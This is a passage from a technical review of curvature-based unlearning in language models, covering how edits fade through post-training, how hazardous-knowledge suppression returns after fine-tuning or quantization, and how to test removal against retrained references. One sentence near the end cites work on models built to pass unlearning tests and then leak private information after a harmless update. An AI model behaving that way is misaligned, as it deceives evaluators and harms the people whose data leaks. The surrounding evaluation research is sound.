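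*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary loss with the KL divergence by adding random changes of different sizes to language models' hidden states, the intermediate vectors a model computes for each token. The gradient alone predicted the resulting change in the ordinary loss almost as well as the gradient and curvature together, while curvature alone did much worse. For the KL divergence, curvature alone predicted the effect of moderate changes well, but the effect of very small changes was too weak to measure reliably.

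The experiment probably overstates how badly curvature alone would do for weight edits. Mudarisov and colleagues changed the hidden states for one prediction at a time, where the gradient of the ordinary loss is almost never zero. A weight edit affects every token, so the gradients from different tokens can partly cancel.

KL divergence still requires small steps because only its value and slope are zero at the start. Its curvature changes as the probabilities change. Consider a choice between two tokens, with an edit that shifts the difference between their logits:

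| Probability of one token, before and after | KL predicted by the quadratic | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.989 | 0.000050 | 0.000051 |
| 0.99 to 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 2.64 | 1.61 |

The quadratic model's estimate is almost exact for the small change, too low by a factor of six when a confident prediction becomes uncertain, and too high when an uncertain prediction becomes confident. These errors would appear even if the logits were exactly linear in the weights. An unlearning edit that accidentally destroys a confident prediction on the retain set would therefore do far more damage than the quadratic model estimates.

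Stationarity also lasts for only one step if the developer keeps measuring KL divergence from the original model. After that step, the divergence has a gradient that pulls the weights back towards the original model. K-FADE avoids this gradient by measuring each step against the latest model, but then nothing limits the total distance from the original. Including the gradient from the second step onwards would limit that distance by pulling the weights towards the post-trained model instead of the base model.

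### Making the model easier to edit

A developer who is still training a model can also make later edits less damaging. Watts and colleagues used Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions with low curvature. Fine-tuning OLMo-60M on code raised its pretraining loss by 0.1 if the model had been trained with SAM and by 0.5 if it had not, at the same loss on the code. The quadratic model was also more accurate for models trained with SAM.

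SAM roughly doubles the compute for each training step, but using it only near the end of training kept much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues applied it during a 50-billion-token middle stage of training OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits then lowered the average benchmark score from 42.9 to 40.6, compared with a drop from 43.2 to 38.9 with the standard optimiser. They did not test pruning or unlearning. Lower curvature could make unlearning less effective, because if the loss is also flatter on the forget set, the same deletion will remove less of what the model is meant to forget.

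## Carrying a removal across later training

A developer who must remove pretraining data from a post-trained model can edit the base model and repeat post-training, edit the post-trained model directly, or compute the edit on the base model and add it to the post-trained weights. Repeating post-training takes the most compute. Editing the post-trained model directly is subject to the gradient and curvature errors described in the previous section. Adding a stored edit takes almost no compute, but a correct edit for the base model is usually inaccurate once the model has been post-trained.

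### How post-training fades an edit

Suppose a developer runs post-training twice on the same data in the same order, once from the base weights $w_0$ and once from the edited weights $w_0+\delta$. If the post-training loss is quadratic with a fixed Hessian $H$, and each step subtracts $r$ times the gradient, then each step multiplies the difference between the two runs by $I-rH$. After $T$ steps the difference is

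$$\delta_T=(I-rH)^{T}\,\delta .$$

In a direction with curvature $h$, a share $(1-rh)^T$ of the edit remains, which is close to $e^{-rTh}$ when $rh$ is small. The table uses $r=0.01$ and $T=200$ and assumes that the right edit to the base model was −1.

| Curvature of the post-training loss | Share of the edit that survives | Right edit after post-training | Error from adding −1 unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
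| 1 | 13% | −0.13 | overshoots by 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 82% | −0.82 | overshoots by 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 98% | −0.98 | overshoots by 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 271% | −2.71 | falls short by 1.71 |

The retrained reference goes through post-training too, so fading does not necessarily mean that the removal has failed. If the forget set raised a weight by 1 during pretraining, and the post-training loss has a curvature of 1 in that direction, the original model and the reference end up only 0.13 apart. Adding the old edit unchanged would then push the model well past the reference.

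Adding the stored edit unchanged would also damage the post-trained behaviour. If post-training ended at a minimum, an unchanged edit of −1 along the direction with curvature 1 raises the post-training loss by 0.5, while the faded edit raises it by 0.009. A stored edit is therefore safe to add unchanged only where the post-training loss is nearly flat.

If a developer edits the base model before post-training, the edit automatically fades by the right amount. Errors in the edit fade too, so post-training repairs damage to whatever its data exercise. Damage remains in directions where the post-training loss is flat, such as damage to a rare fact that the post-training data never mention.

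Post-training can regrow a weight that Optimal Brain Surgeon has deleted. In the two-weight example, deleting the first weight changes the weights $(1,2)$ by $(-1,+1)$. If the post-training loss has the same Hessian as the retain loss and its minimum at $(1,2)$, 200 steps of post-training shrink the edit to $(-0.34,+0.54)$, and the deleted weight returns to 0.66. Without compensation, it would return to 0.87. Compensation slows the regrowth because it turns the edit towards flatter directions of the loss.

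The developer can prevent regrowth by freezing the masked weights at zero. In the example, if the developer skipped compensation, post-training then raises the second weight from 2 to 2.87, close to the 3 that the formula would have given. Freezing the mask before post-training could therefore make compensation unnecessary for behaviour that the post-training data cover. Freezing doesn't stop the surviving weights from relearning what the deletion removed.

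A stored Optimal Brain Surgeon edit may not delete its target weight if the developer adds it after post-training. If post-training has moved the weight from 1 to 1.2, adding the stored change of −1 leaves it at 0.2. The developer has to recompute the update from the current weights, as ZK-APEX does for its compensation.

### Influence through several training stages

Research on training data attribution, which estimates how each training example affected a model, has produced formulas for this problem. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into segments and treat the gradient and Hessian as stable within each one. For a model trained in two stages, they estimate that leaving out a first-stage example would change the final weights by

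$$\Delta w\approx\frac{1}{N_1}\;e^{-r_2T_2H_2}\,\big(I-e^{-r_1T_1H_1}\big)H_1^{-1}\,g_1 .$$

The subscripts give the stage, $N_1$ is the number of first-stage examples, and $g_1$ is the average gradient of the omitted example. The first exponential is the survival factor, and everything to its right is a Newton-type removal step for the base model.

The bracket corrects for unfinished training, which the ordinary Newton step doesn't account for. In a direction with curvature $h$, it replaces $1/h$ with $(1-e^{-r_1T_1h})/h$, which never exceeds $r_1T_1$ when $h$ is positive. Training makes little progress along flat directions, so the omitted example can't have moved the weights far along them. Bae and colleagues point out that this correction behaves much like damping with $\lambda=1/(r_1T_1)$. Developers can therefore estimate a value for $\lambda$ from the training schedule instead of tuning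 it by hand.

EK-FAC makes the formula practical, because the exponentials only change its eigenvalues. The cheapest version needs one curvature fit per stage.

The two-stage tests used small image tasks. In one, a network learned to read digits rotated by four different angles and then trained on a fifth. Bae and colleagues retrained it on random subsets of the first-stage data and checked whether their method ranked the resulting changes correctly. It did better than ordinary influence functions, which merge both stages into one dataset and assume that the final weights are optimal for all of it. But a correct ranking doesn't show that the predicted changes are the right size, which an unlearning edit also requires.

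Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, trace the answers of a fine-tuned language model with about 3 billion weights back to its pretraining data. They treat fine-tuning as if it had included a penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ for moving away from the base model. Differentiating the condition for a minimum gives a survival factor of

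$$\alpha\,(H+\alpha I)^{-1}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, 33% of an edit survives where the curvature is 1 and 98% where it is 0.01, a pattern similar to the exponential's. Their printed formula omits the leading $\alpha$. The omission doesn't change the ranking of pretraining examples, but at $\alpha=0.5$ it would make an unlearning edit twice as large as it should be. The real fine-tuning had no such penalty, so a developer must also choose $\alpha$ afterwards. The method assumes that the weights stayed close to the base model.

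### Where fixed curvature fails

The survival formula predicts that where the loss curves downwards, later training amplifies an edit instead of shrinking it (last row of the first table). The Gauss-Newton approximation behind K-FAC has no negative curvature, so estimates based on it would not predict this amplification.

Curvature also changes during post-training. Splitting the run into shorter segments helps but requires more curvature fits. A large edit causes a different problem because the edited and unedited runs pass through regions with different curvature, and no single matrix describes both.

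How much of the removal survives also depends on the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. The survival factor per step becomes $I-rPH$, where $P$ is the rescaling matrix, so a change along a direction that is flat for plain gradient descent may fade quickly under Adam. In reinforcement learning, the two runs also train on different data because they generate different attempts. The difference between the runs then includes new gradients that the formula leaves out.

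A developer can measure how much of the edit survives by briefly fine-tuning the original and edited base models on the same data in the same order, then subtracting one set of weights from the other. If most of the edit remains but the unwanted behaviour has returned, other weights now produce it.

### Adding an edit back after fine-tuning

McKinney and colleagues tested how well suppression of hazardous knowledge survives further training. They took Zephyr-7B models edited with K-FADE, RMU and ELM, plus the original as a control, and fine-tuned all their weights for 200 steps of eight examples each, or about 1,600 examples in total. They used three kinds of text: encyclopedia articles, harmless biology papers, and a small part of the forget set.

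Nearly all the lost accuracy on the WMDP biology questions came back. For RMU and ELM, even the encyclopedia text restored the original scores. Text that contains little of the hazardous material can't have retaught it to the models in 200 steps, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. K-FADE's removal held up best against the encyclopedia text but failed against the biology papers.

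The survival formula may explain this difference. K-FADE's retain set here was largely encyclopedia text, so its edit lies mostly in directions where the loss on such text is flat. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and equal forget gradients, a plain gradient edit keeps 70% of its length after the fading in the first table, while a Newton-type edit keeps 98%. The loss on biology papers probably has much more curvature in the directions K-FADE uses.

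This explanation is only qualitative. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, so 200 steps of plain gradient descent would cause noticeable fading only along directions with curvatures in the hundreds. But McKinney and colleagues used AdamW, whose effective learning rate can be far higher.

They then added the stored edit to the fine-tuned weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(w_{\text{unlearned}}-w_{\text{base}}).$$

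This lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even for models that had trained on part of the forget set. It recovered only part of the original suppression, but more with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. A company that sells fine-tuning through an online service could therefore add the edit after each customer's run. The method offers no protection once other people have the weights, because they can leave the edit out.

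The total size of the edit in this test is unclear. The formula adds the edit once, to a fine-tuned version of the original model. But McKinney and colleagues also describe the test as re-applying an edit after fine-tuning the unlearned model. In that case the surviving part of the first edit is still present, and in the fixed-curvature example the total would be 1.13 times the original edit where the curvature is 1 and 1.98 times where it is 0.01. The plot of the results shows only accuracy on the hazardous questions, so it doesn't show how much the addition damaged ordinary behaviour.

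Other suppression methods are just as fragile. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model forget everything outside a chosen domain. It reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of attacks on the edited model to about 40%, and recommends the method only for models that nobody will train further.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this kind of relapse. Unlearning can make a model less likely to give any of the answers that express some knowledge, without changing the relative probabilities of those answers. Fine-tuning on loosely related text can then make all of them more likely together. The account applies to knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning and lost through updates such as gradient ascent. Its mathematics doesn't cover pretraining, so we can't use it to determine what happened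 to Zephyr's biology knowledge.

### A mask from the base model

ZK-APEX recomputes its compensation on the personalised model but keeps a mask chosen on the base model. Maheri and colleagues defend the old mask with a bound on how far personalisation can change each weight's score:

$$|S_i(w)-S_i(w_0)|\le\alpha_i\|BA\|+O(\|BA\|^2).$$

Here $BA$ is the change made by a low-rank adapter such as LoRA, and $\alpha_i$ depends on the weight's size and on the gradient and curvature of the forget loss. The bound is useful only if the change is small.

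With constant curvature, the difference can be written exactly. If $v$ is the fine-tuning drift and $g_f$ is the forget gradient at the base weights, then

$$S_i(w)-S_i(w_0)=-g_{f,i}\,v_i-w_i\sum_{j\ne i}[H_f]_{ij}\,v_j-\tfrac12[H_f]_{ii}\,v_i^2 .$$

When a weight's forget gradient is near zero, its own movement matters little because the effect is quadratic. The sum is a bigger concern because it adds up the movements of all the other weights. With the forget Hessian $H_A$ from the two-weight example, the first weight has a score of 1.5. If fine-tuning raises the second weight from 2 to 2.5 and leaves the first unchanged, the first weight's score falls to 0.5.

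A small change in scores can also change the mask a lot. The mask is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap between the lowest score inside it and the highest score outside it exceeds the combined error of those two scores. When a mask selects 4% of millions of weights, many scores will lie very close to the cutoff. Swapping weights with nearly equal scores may do little harm, but the bound doesn't cover that.

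The main vision experiment used full fine-tuning, which is outside the small, low-rank setting that motivates the bound. The AdaptFormer experiment is closer to that setting because it left the base weights unchanged. Compensation recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost on the drawings with AdaptFormer, compared with about 99% after full fine-tuning. If a stale mask were the main problem, AdaptFormer should have had the higher recovery. Forget-set accuracy matched the retrained reference in both experiments.

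These results suggest the method can work outside the bound's assumptions, but they don't test the bound. Recovery on the drawings depends mostly on compensation, and the matching forget accuracy is hard to interpret given the doubts about the reference. AdaptFormer also adds a separate nonlinear branch, so its effect isn't a low-rank change to the existing weights. A direct test would be to compute a second mask on the personalised model, measure how much the two masks overlap, and compare the forgetting each one produces.

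### Whether to remove early or late

Later training may itself weaken an old influence, which raises the question of whether a developer gains by waiting. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, prove a result about this for continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. Each new task minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_{\text{previous}}\|^2$. If the developer does nothing to remove a task and then trains on $m$ others, the distance between the model and one that never saw the task is at most

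$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\Big)^{m},$$

where $L$ limits the size of the gradients and $\mu$ is the lowest curvature in the region that training visits. With $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, ten later tasks shrink this limit to 39% of its starting value. With $\mu=-0.1$, they raise it to 287%. The theorem therefore guarantees that waiting helps only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, which a language model's loss does not. Where old influences do fade, the model also loses what it learned from early tasks that the developer wants to keep.

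Hu and colleagues also derive an active correction. They store each task's change to the weights and an approximate Hessian. To remove a task, they reverse its change and multiply the result by one factor of $\lambda(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ for each later task that remains. This is the same survival factor that follows from the fine-tuning penalty above. They tested the correction on 30 image-classification tasks, training only the last three layers of a network, which contain about 420,000 weights.

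| Method | Total time | Peak memory | Final distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 s | 0.9 GB | 0 |
| Gauss-Newton correction | 269 s | 5.7 GB | 0.0087 |
| Diagonal correction | 284 s | 1.1 GB | 0.0094 |
| Gauss-Newton, discarding older records | 265 s | 2.2 GB | 0.0463 |
| No correction | 261 s | 1.0 GB | 0.0835 |

Carrying the edit through later curvature cuts the error almost tenfold. The diagonal version does nearly as well as Gauss-Newton, unlike in K-FADE's tests. The penalty may explain this, because when $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature, the factor is close to the identity whatever the Hessian is. Ordinary post-training has no such penalty, so the result may not hold there.

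The final error was also about twice as large when requests reached back to older tasks as when each request covered only tasks learned since the previous deletion. An older task has already affected the stored curvature and corrections, so removing it late means correcting earlier corrections. To certify a removal, Hu and colleagues also add random noise scaled to the error bound. Their guarantee relies on the penalty and on training staying within a bounded region, neither of which standard post-training ensures.

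Methods that use only forget-set gradients can have the most trouble removing data that the model has just learned. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 5.3 to 7.9 when other training had followed the safety data, but by only 0.2 when the safety data came last. In a 14-billion-weight Qwen model whose safety training came last, the same procedure made refusals slightly more likely. The recency effect probably occurs because a model that has just fitted the forget set has a small gradient on it, so gradient ascent starts slowly. K-FADE should be less affected because it rescales every step to a fixed predicted size. A faster fall in probability doesn't mean that the model matches the retrained reference more closely.

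A developer who receives repeated removal requests has more reason to keep the base model. *CATA* (2026) stores every unlearning edit as a change from the same pretrained weights. Each time a new request arrives, it combines the edits and applies the result to those weights. This avoids applying each edit to a model that earlier edits have changed. The developer still has to repeat post-training to get a finished assistant, so it makes sense to collect requests and process them just before a planned post-training run.

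When a request can't wait that long, it is safer to recompute the mask and compensation on the post-trained model, with a retain set that covers what post-training added. Adding an old edit takes much less work and may be enough to suppress an output until the next full run. To approximate retraining, the developer would first have to multiply the edit by the survival factor, which requires the curvature of both the post-training loss and the base model.

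## Judging whether the influence is gone

After an edit, a developer has to check whether the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The developer first needs a reference model retrained without that set, because otherwise nobody can tell whether any later test score is too high or too low.

### Building the reference

Few developers will retrain a frontier model to check one edit, but they can test the removal method on a small model. The small model should go through the same training stages in the same order as the large one, with the forget set introduced at the same stage. The developer then applies the edit, trains a second small model through the same stages, including post-training, but without the forget set, and compares the two.

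The comparison needs several reference models, because two models trained on identical data with different random seeds also give different answers. Suppose three references have losses of 2.10, 2.13 and 2.16 on the forget set. An edited model with a loss of 2.15 is within that range, but a loss of 2.60 would mean the edit had raised the loss too far.

Models whose training data is known can also show which scores are worth using. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model on facts about TOFU's invented authors and 30 on similar text without those facts. They checked how well each score separated the two groups. Given a random model from each group, Truth Ratio ranked the pair correctly 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ROUGE.

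If the edited model matches the reference models, the method works for that model size, dataset and training history, but the same damping and mask could still fail on a model a hundred times larger.

### Comparing outputs

The developer should compare the models on the forget set, on related material that the model should keep, and on unrelated text. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, show why related material needs its own test. They tested the unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary exam questions on virology, college biology and computer security as the related material. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, cut accuracy by 53.9% of its original value on the hazardous questions and by 49.2% on the related ones. Perplexity on encyclopedia text hardly changed, so a test on unrelated text alone would have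 missed the damage.

On the forget set, the target is the reference's score. A simple measure is the share of the gap that the edit closes:

$$\frac{\text{original}-\text{edited}}{\text{original}-\text{reference}}.$$

For the Scala experiment with ZK-APEX, accuracy gives $(65.3-61.8)/(65.3-61.5)=0.92$. For Fisher Removal on the Piqa questions, exposure after 256 deletions gives about 22.

If the goal is to match retraining, a value above 1 is an error, because the edit has removed something that retraining would have left, such as the ability to guess an answer from other data. Overshooting can also reveal what the developer deleted. In tests by Dorna and colleagues, the retrained reference model scored 0.31 out of 1 for forgetting and 1.00 for privacy, which was measured with membership tests. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain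 set, scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.003 for privacy. If the goal is only to suppress dangerous answers, overshooting on those answers matters much less.

A high p-value, such as a Forget Quality near 1, does not prove a match either. The test assumes that the edited and reference models' distributions are equal, so a high value may only mean that there was too little data to detect a difference. The p-value falls below 0.05 only when the largest gap between the distributions exceeds about 0.10 with 400 questions, or about 0.30 with the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest task.

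K-FADE's measured gap was about 0.04, but because of sampling error, the true gap could be roughly 0.14. A better test would set a tolerance in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. For a tolerance of 0.05, this takes at least about 1,500 questions, even if the measured gap is almost zero. Passing would still show similarity on only one statistic.

### Membership tests

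On a membership-inference attack, the edited model's AUC should match the reference's, which may not be exactly 50% if the forget set and the unseen text differ in other ways. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, therefore score the edited model as

$$s=1-\min\left(\frac{|\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{edited}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}|}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reference}}},\,1\right).$$

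If the reference has an AUC of 0.52 and the edited model has an AUC of 0.20, the score is only 0.38. The edited model would score very well if the lowest AUC were treated as best.

A good score shows that this attack separates the two sets about as well on the edited model as on the reference, but a stronger attack might still succeed. The test is also uninformative if the attack barely worked before the edit, as in the ZK-APEX vision experiment, where the AUC started at 54%.

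It isn't clear how stable these tests are. For an attack based on the model's loss, Dorna and colleagues report a stability of 0.48 out of 1 under 4-bit quantization, while Lee and colleagues report 0.94. Their formulas differ, but if both groups had tested the same models, Lee and colleagues' figure could not exceed 0.65. So most of the disagreement must come from the models they tested or how they scaled the scores.

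An outsider might also look for signs that the developer unlearned something. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on whether they leave such signs, and on forgetting, retention and "auditability". They measure auditability by how well the drop in log-probability between the original and edited models separates the forget set from the retain set. None of the methods passed all four tests when forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors.

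Auditability is evidence that the edit changed the model's behaviour on the requested data, but suppressing outputs can produce the same evidence. A correct removal could also fail this test if the forget set had so little influence that retraining would barely change the probability the model assigns to that data. Tiwary and colleagues improve the scores with a filter that drafts answers using the original model and rejects those that reveal forgotten content. This is suppression because the original weights are still in use.

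### Rewording and internal traces

An edit can stop a model from answering one wording of a question but not another. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold. A developer should reword the questions, reverse them, and add questions about facts that follow from the forgotten ones, then ask both the edited model and the reference model. If their answers match, the forgetting doesn't depend on the original wording. Even then, the information could still be in the weights, because a model can represent a fact internally without producing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that hidden states often retain knowledge after unlearning has suppressed the output.

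Lee and colleagues measure these internal traces by moving hidden states between models. They run the original model on a forgotten fact, replace its hidden states at layer $l$ with the reference's, and record the fall in the answer's log-probability, $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$. Repeating this with the edited model's hidden states gives $\Delta_l^{\text{edit}}$. Their score for each fact is

$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{edit}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}},$$

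where the sums cover layers with $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$ above 0.05, and clipping limits each ratio to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that the edited model's states carry no more of it than the reference's do.

This score correctly ranked models with and without the forgotten facts 97% of the time, the best of 20 measures. A measure based on Fisher information did so 71% of the time. However, the score is capped at 1, so it doesn't show overshooting, and an edit that scrambles the hidden states can also score 1.

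### Changes in curvature

TRIAGE uses curvature to show where an edit has changed the model. For a body of text $C$, it compares the diagonal empirical Fisher $\widehat F$ at the original weights $\theta$ and the edited weights $\theta'$:

$$\Delta(C)=100\%\times\frac{\|\widehat F(C;\theta)-\widehat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\widehat F(C;\theta)\|}.$$

Ataee and Triantafillou call an edit a "no-op" if this shift is below 1.5% on forget, related and unrelated text. An edit is "globally destructive" if the shift on unrelated text exceeds 1% and is at least three quarters of the larger of the shifts on forget and related text. Any other edit is "partially localized" if the shift is larger on forget text than on related text, and "collateral dominant" if it isn't.

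The table gives four of the twelve results for Llama 3.1 8B. DPO trains the model to prefer a replacement answer, and LoKU+FILA uses Fisher information to initialise low-rank adapters.

| Method | Accuracy lost, hazardous / related | Fisher shift, forget / related / unrelated | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% / 27.9% | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2% | Partially localized |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% / 49.2% | 6.4% / 6.6% / 0.5% | Collateral dominant |
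| DPO | 9.3% / 6.6% | 7.6% / 17.8% / 0.2% | Collateral dominant |
| LoKU+FILA | 58.9% / 59.0% | 14.2% / 14.4% / 12.2% | Globally destructive |

The shift on unrelated text clearly identifies broken models, but finer distinctions are less reliable. RMU and Adaptive-RMU fall into different classes, yet for both methods the forget and related shifts differ by less than the uncertainty in the related shift. Across the twelve methods, the gap between forget and related shifts was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy (−0.13).

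Ataee and Triantafillou say that a shift does not prove removal, because the empirical Fisher can rise simply because the model now predicts the text badly, even if the knowledge is still in the weights. A small shift is also ambiguous. Most edits on TOFU produced shifts near zero, which could mean either that they correctly removed a small fine-tuning effect or that they removed nothing.

TRIAGE also measures changes in the diagonal Hessian, estimated from random perturbations of the weights. Three methods that left the Fisher almost unchanged still showed Hessian shifts of 22–29%. Much of this shift is probably estimation noise, so a developer should first measure how much two estimates for the same model differ.

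### Training the model again

Brief training on harmless text can reveal knowledge that an edit has only hidden. The retrained reference model needs the same training for a fair comparison, because it may improve too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models that store facts as vectors. In that study, the retrained model also recovered forgotten facts after an update that contained none of them.

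Dorna and colleagues divide the reference's gain by the edited model's gain and cap the result at 1. If training raises the reference's score by 0.10 and the edited model's by 0.40, the result is 0.25, which suggests that the edited model had kept more of the forget set's influence than the reference had. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models edited with the proposed method relearned the forget set more slowly than those edited with gradient ascent, but were less resistant to relearning than the retrained model.

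Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sort edits by whether brief training reverses the forgetting and whether the edit damages retained abilities. Most of their single deletions from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, were reversible and did limited damage. For example, gradient ascent with a KL penalty reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate, and one pass over the forget set brought it back to about 77%. But that pass showed the model the deleted data again. They judged recovery against the original model, and a model retrained without the forget set might also have learned much of it in one pass. They found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible.

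Resistance to retraining can also mean the model is broken. In the TRIAGE experiments, the model regained 5.9 to 30.2 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after edits that changed the target area and left general ability intact. After LoKU+FILA and two other destructive edits, it regained at most 1.2 points because it had already collapsed.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the fragility to edits that mainly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. K-FAC may help because its input factor is built from the same kind of representations, and inverting that factor shifts the update towards their minor components. This could explain why K-FADE better resists training on encyclopedia text, but McKinney and colleagues didn't test this.

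The result also depends on which harmless text the test uses for training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies sentence structure shared with the forgotten text as a main driver of recovery, so a test that uses one unrelated dataset may miss recovery that other text would cause. Passing is evidence only about the kind and amount of training in the test. Tests without any training are weaker still. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models designed to pass such tests and then leak private information after a single harmless update.

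### Quantization

Developers often round a model's weights before release, so they should repeat the tests on the rounded model. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined models edited to forget BBC news articles. These models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles at full precision, but about 54% after 4-bit rounding.

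*QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to the small size of the edit. If a weight changes by less than half a rounding step, the old and new values often round to the same number. For example, if the largest weight is 0.07, 4-bit rounding can use steps of 0.01. An edit of 0.0001 changes the rounded value of about one weight in a hundred.

But each of those weights jumps by a full 0.01. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding points, the average change is still 0.0001, so rounding makes the edit coarser without shrinking it on average. Wang and colleagues propose instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of low forgetting loss, and rounding pushes it out. That explanation is also incomplete, because rounding reversed the edit's side effects along with the forgetting. With gradient ascent plus training on the retain set, rounding raised the score for forgotten articles from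 28.9 to 50.1 and the score for retained knowledge from 34.2 to 47.7.

Rounding doesn't always restore forgotten knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised knowledge of forgotten news by 9.4 points to 28.8, but lowered knowledge of forgotten books by 5.4 points to 25.5. Lee and colleagues found that rounding barely changed the Truth Ratio of edited TOFU models. They also warn that a score may fall simply because rounding has damaged the model's writing, which is another reason to round the reference too.

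Unlearning with Optimal Brain Surgeon might fail differently under quantization. A deleted weight stays at zero if the rounding grid includes zero, but compensation often consists of many small changes to the remaining weights, which rounding makes less precise. Quantization could therefore harm retained behaviour more than it restores the forgotten material. Passing a quantization test would show only that the unlearning survives the rounding format tested, and the model could still relearn the material in later training.

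### What the existing studies tested

The table covers curvature-based edits to generative language models.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Post-training before the edit | Curvature estimate | Retrained reference | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheri and colleagues, ZK-APEX | 125 million | Two rounds of low-rank fine-tuning | Block-wise empirical Fisher | Yes | None |
| Gu and colleagues, Fisher Removal | 125 million to 2.7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | Block-wise empirical Fisher | Yes | None |
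| McKinney and colleagues, invented authors | 1.3 and 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | Diagonal, K-FAC, EK-FAC | Yes | None |
| McKinney and colleagues, hazardous knowledge | 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation | EK-FAC | No | Further training |
| Kudelya and Shirnin | 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | Diagonal Fisher | No | None |
| Merullo and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | None | K-FAC | No | None |
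| Wang and colleagues, news articles | 7 billion | Further training on news | Diagonal empirical Fisher | No | Quantization |
| Ataee and Triantafillou, LoKU+FILA on Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | None | Diagonal Fisher | No | Further training |

No row has both a retrained reference and a recovery test, so we can't tell from these studies whether a model edited with curvature information recovers more than a retrained model would. Ataee and Triantafillou also edited a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but ran their relearning test only on Llama 3.1 8B. Only ZK-APEX combines a retrained reference with a further training stage after the forget set, and it does so on the smallest model.

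Part of this gap would be easy to fill. McKinney and colleagues already had edited and retrained models for the invented authors, and could have given both the same 200 steps of further training.

### What to report

A report on a curvature-based removal should include at least:

- **Training history:** the stage that contained the forget set, every later stage, and the layers the edit could change.
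- **Where the developer measured the curvature:** the base or post-trained weights, the text used, and whether the developer measured it again after each step. If the mask comes from different weights, the report should say so.
- **Curvature estimate:** its structure, any block size, and whether the labels came from the data or the model's predictions.
- **Number of gradients:** the number of passages and tokens, and whether the calculation averaged gradients before squaring them. For hazardous biology, K-FADE used 4,000 retain passages of 512 tokens.
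- **Damping:** its value and its ratio to the average curvature. K-FADE's $10^{-14}$ means little without that ratio.
- **Size of the edit:** the number of deleted weights or the step size, the number of steps, and whether the developer used the retrained reference to choose them.
- **Accuracy of the quadratic model:** the predicted and measured changes in retain loss, for the full edit and for a small fraction of it.
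- **Comparison with retraining:** scores for the original, edited and reference models on forget, related and unrelated data, with the number of questions, the number of references and confidence intervals.
- **Recovery:** the kind and amount of further training, the rounding format, and the change in both the edited model and the reference.
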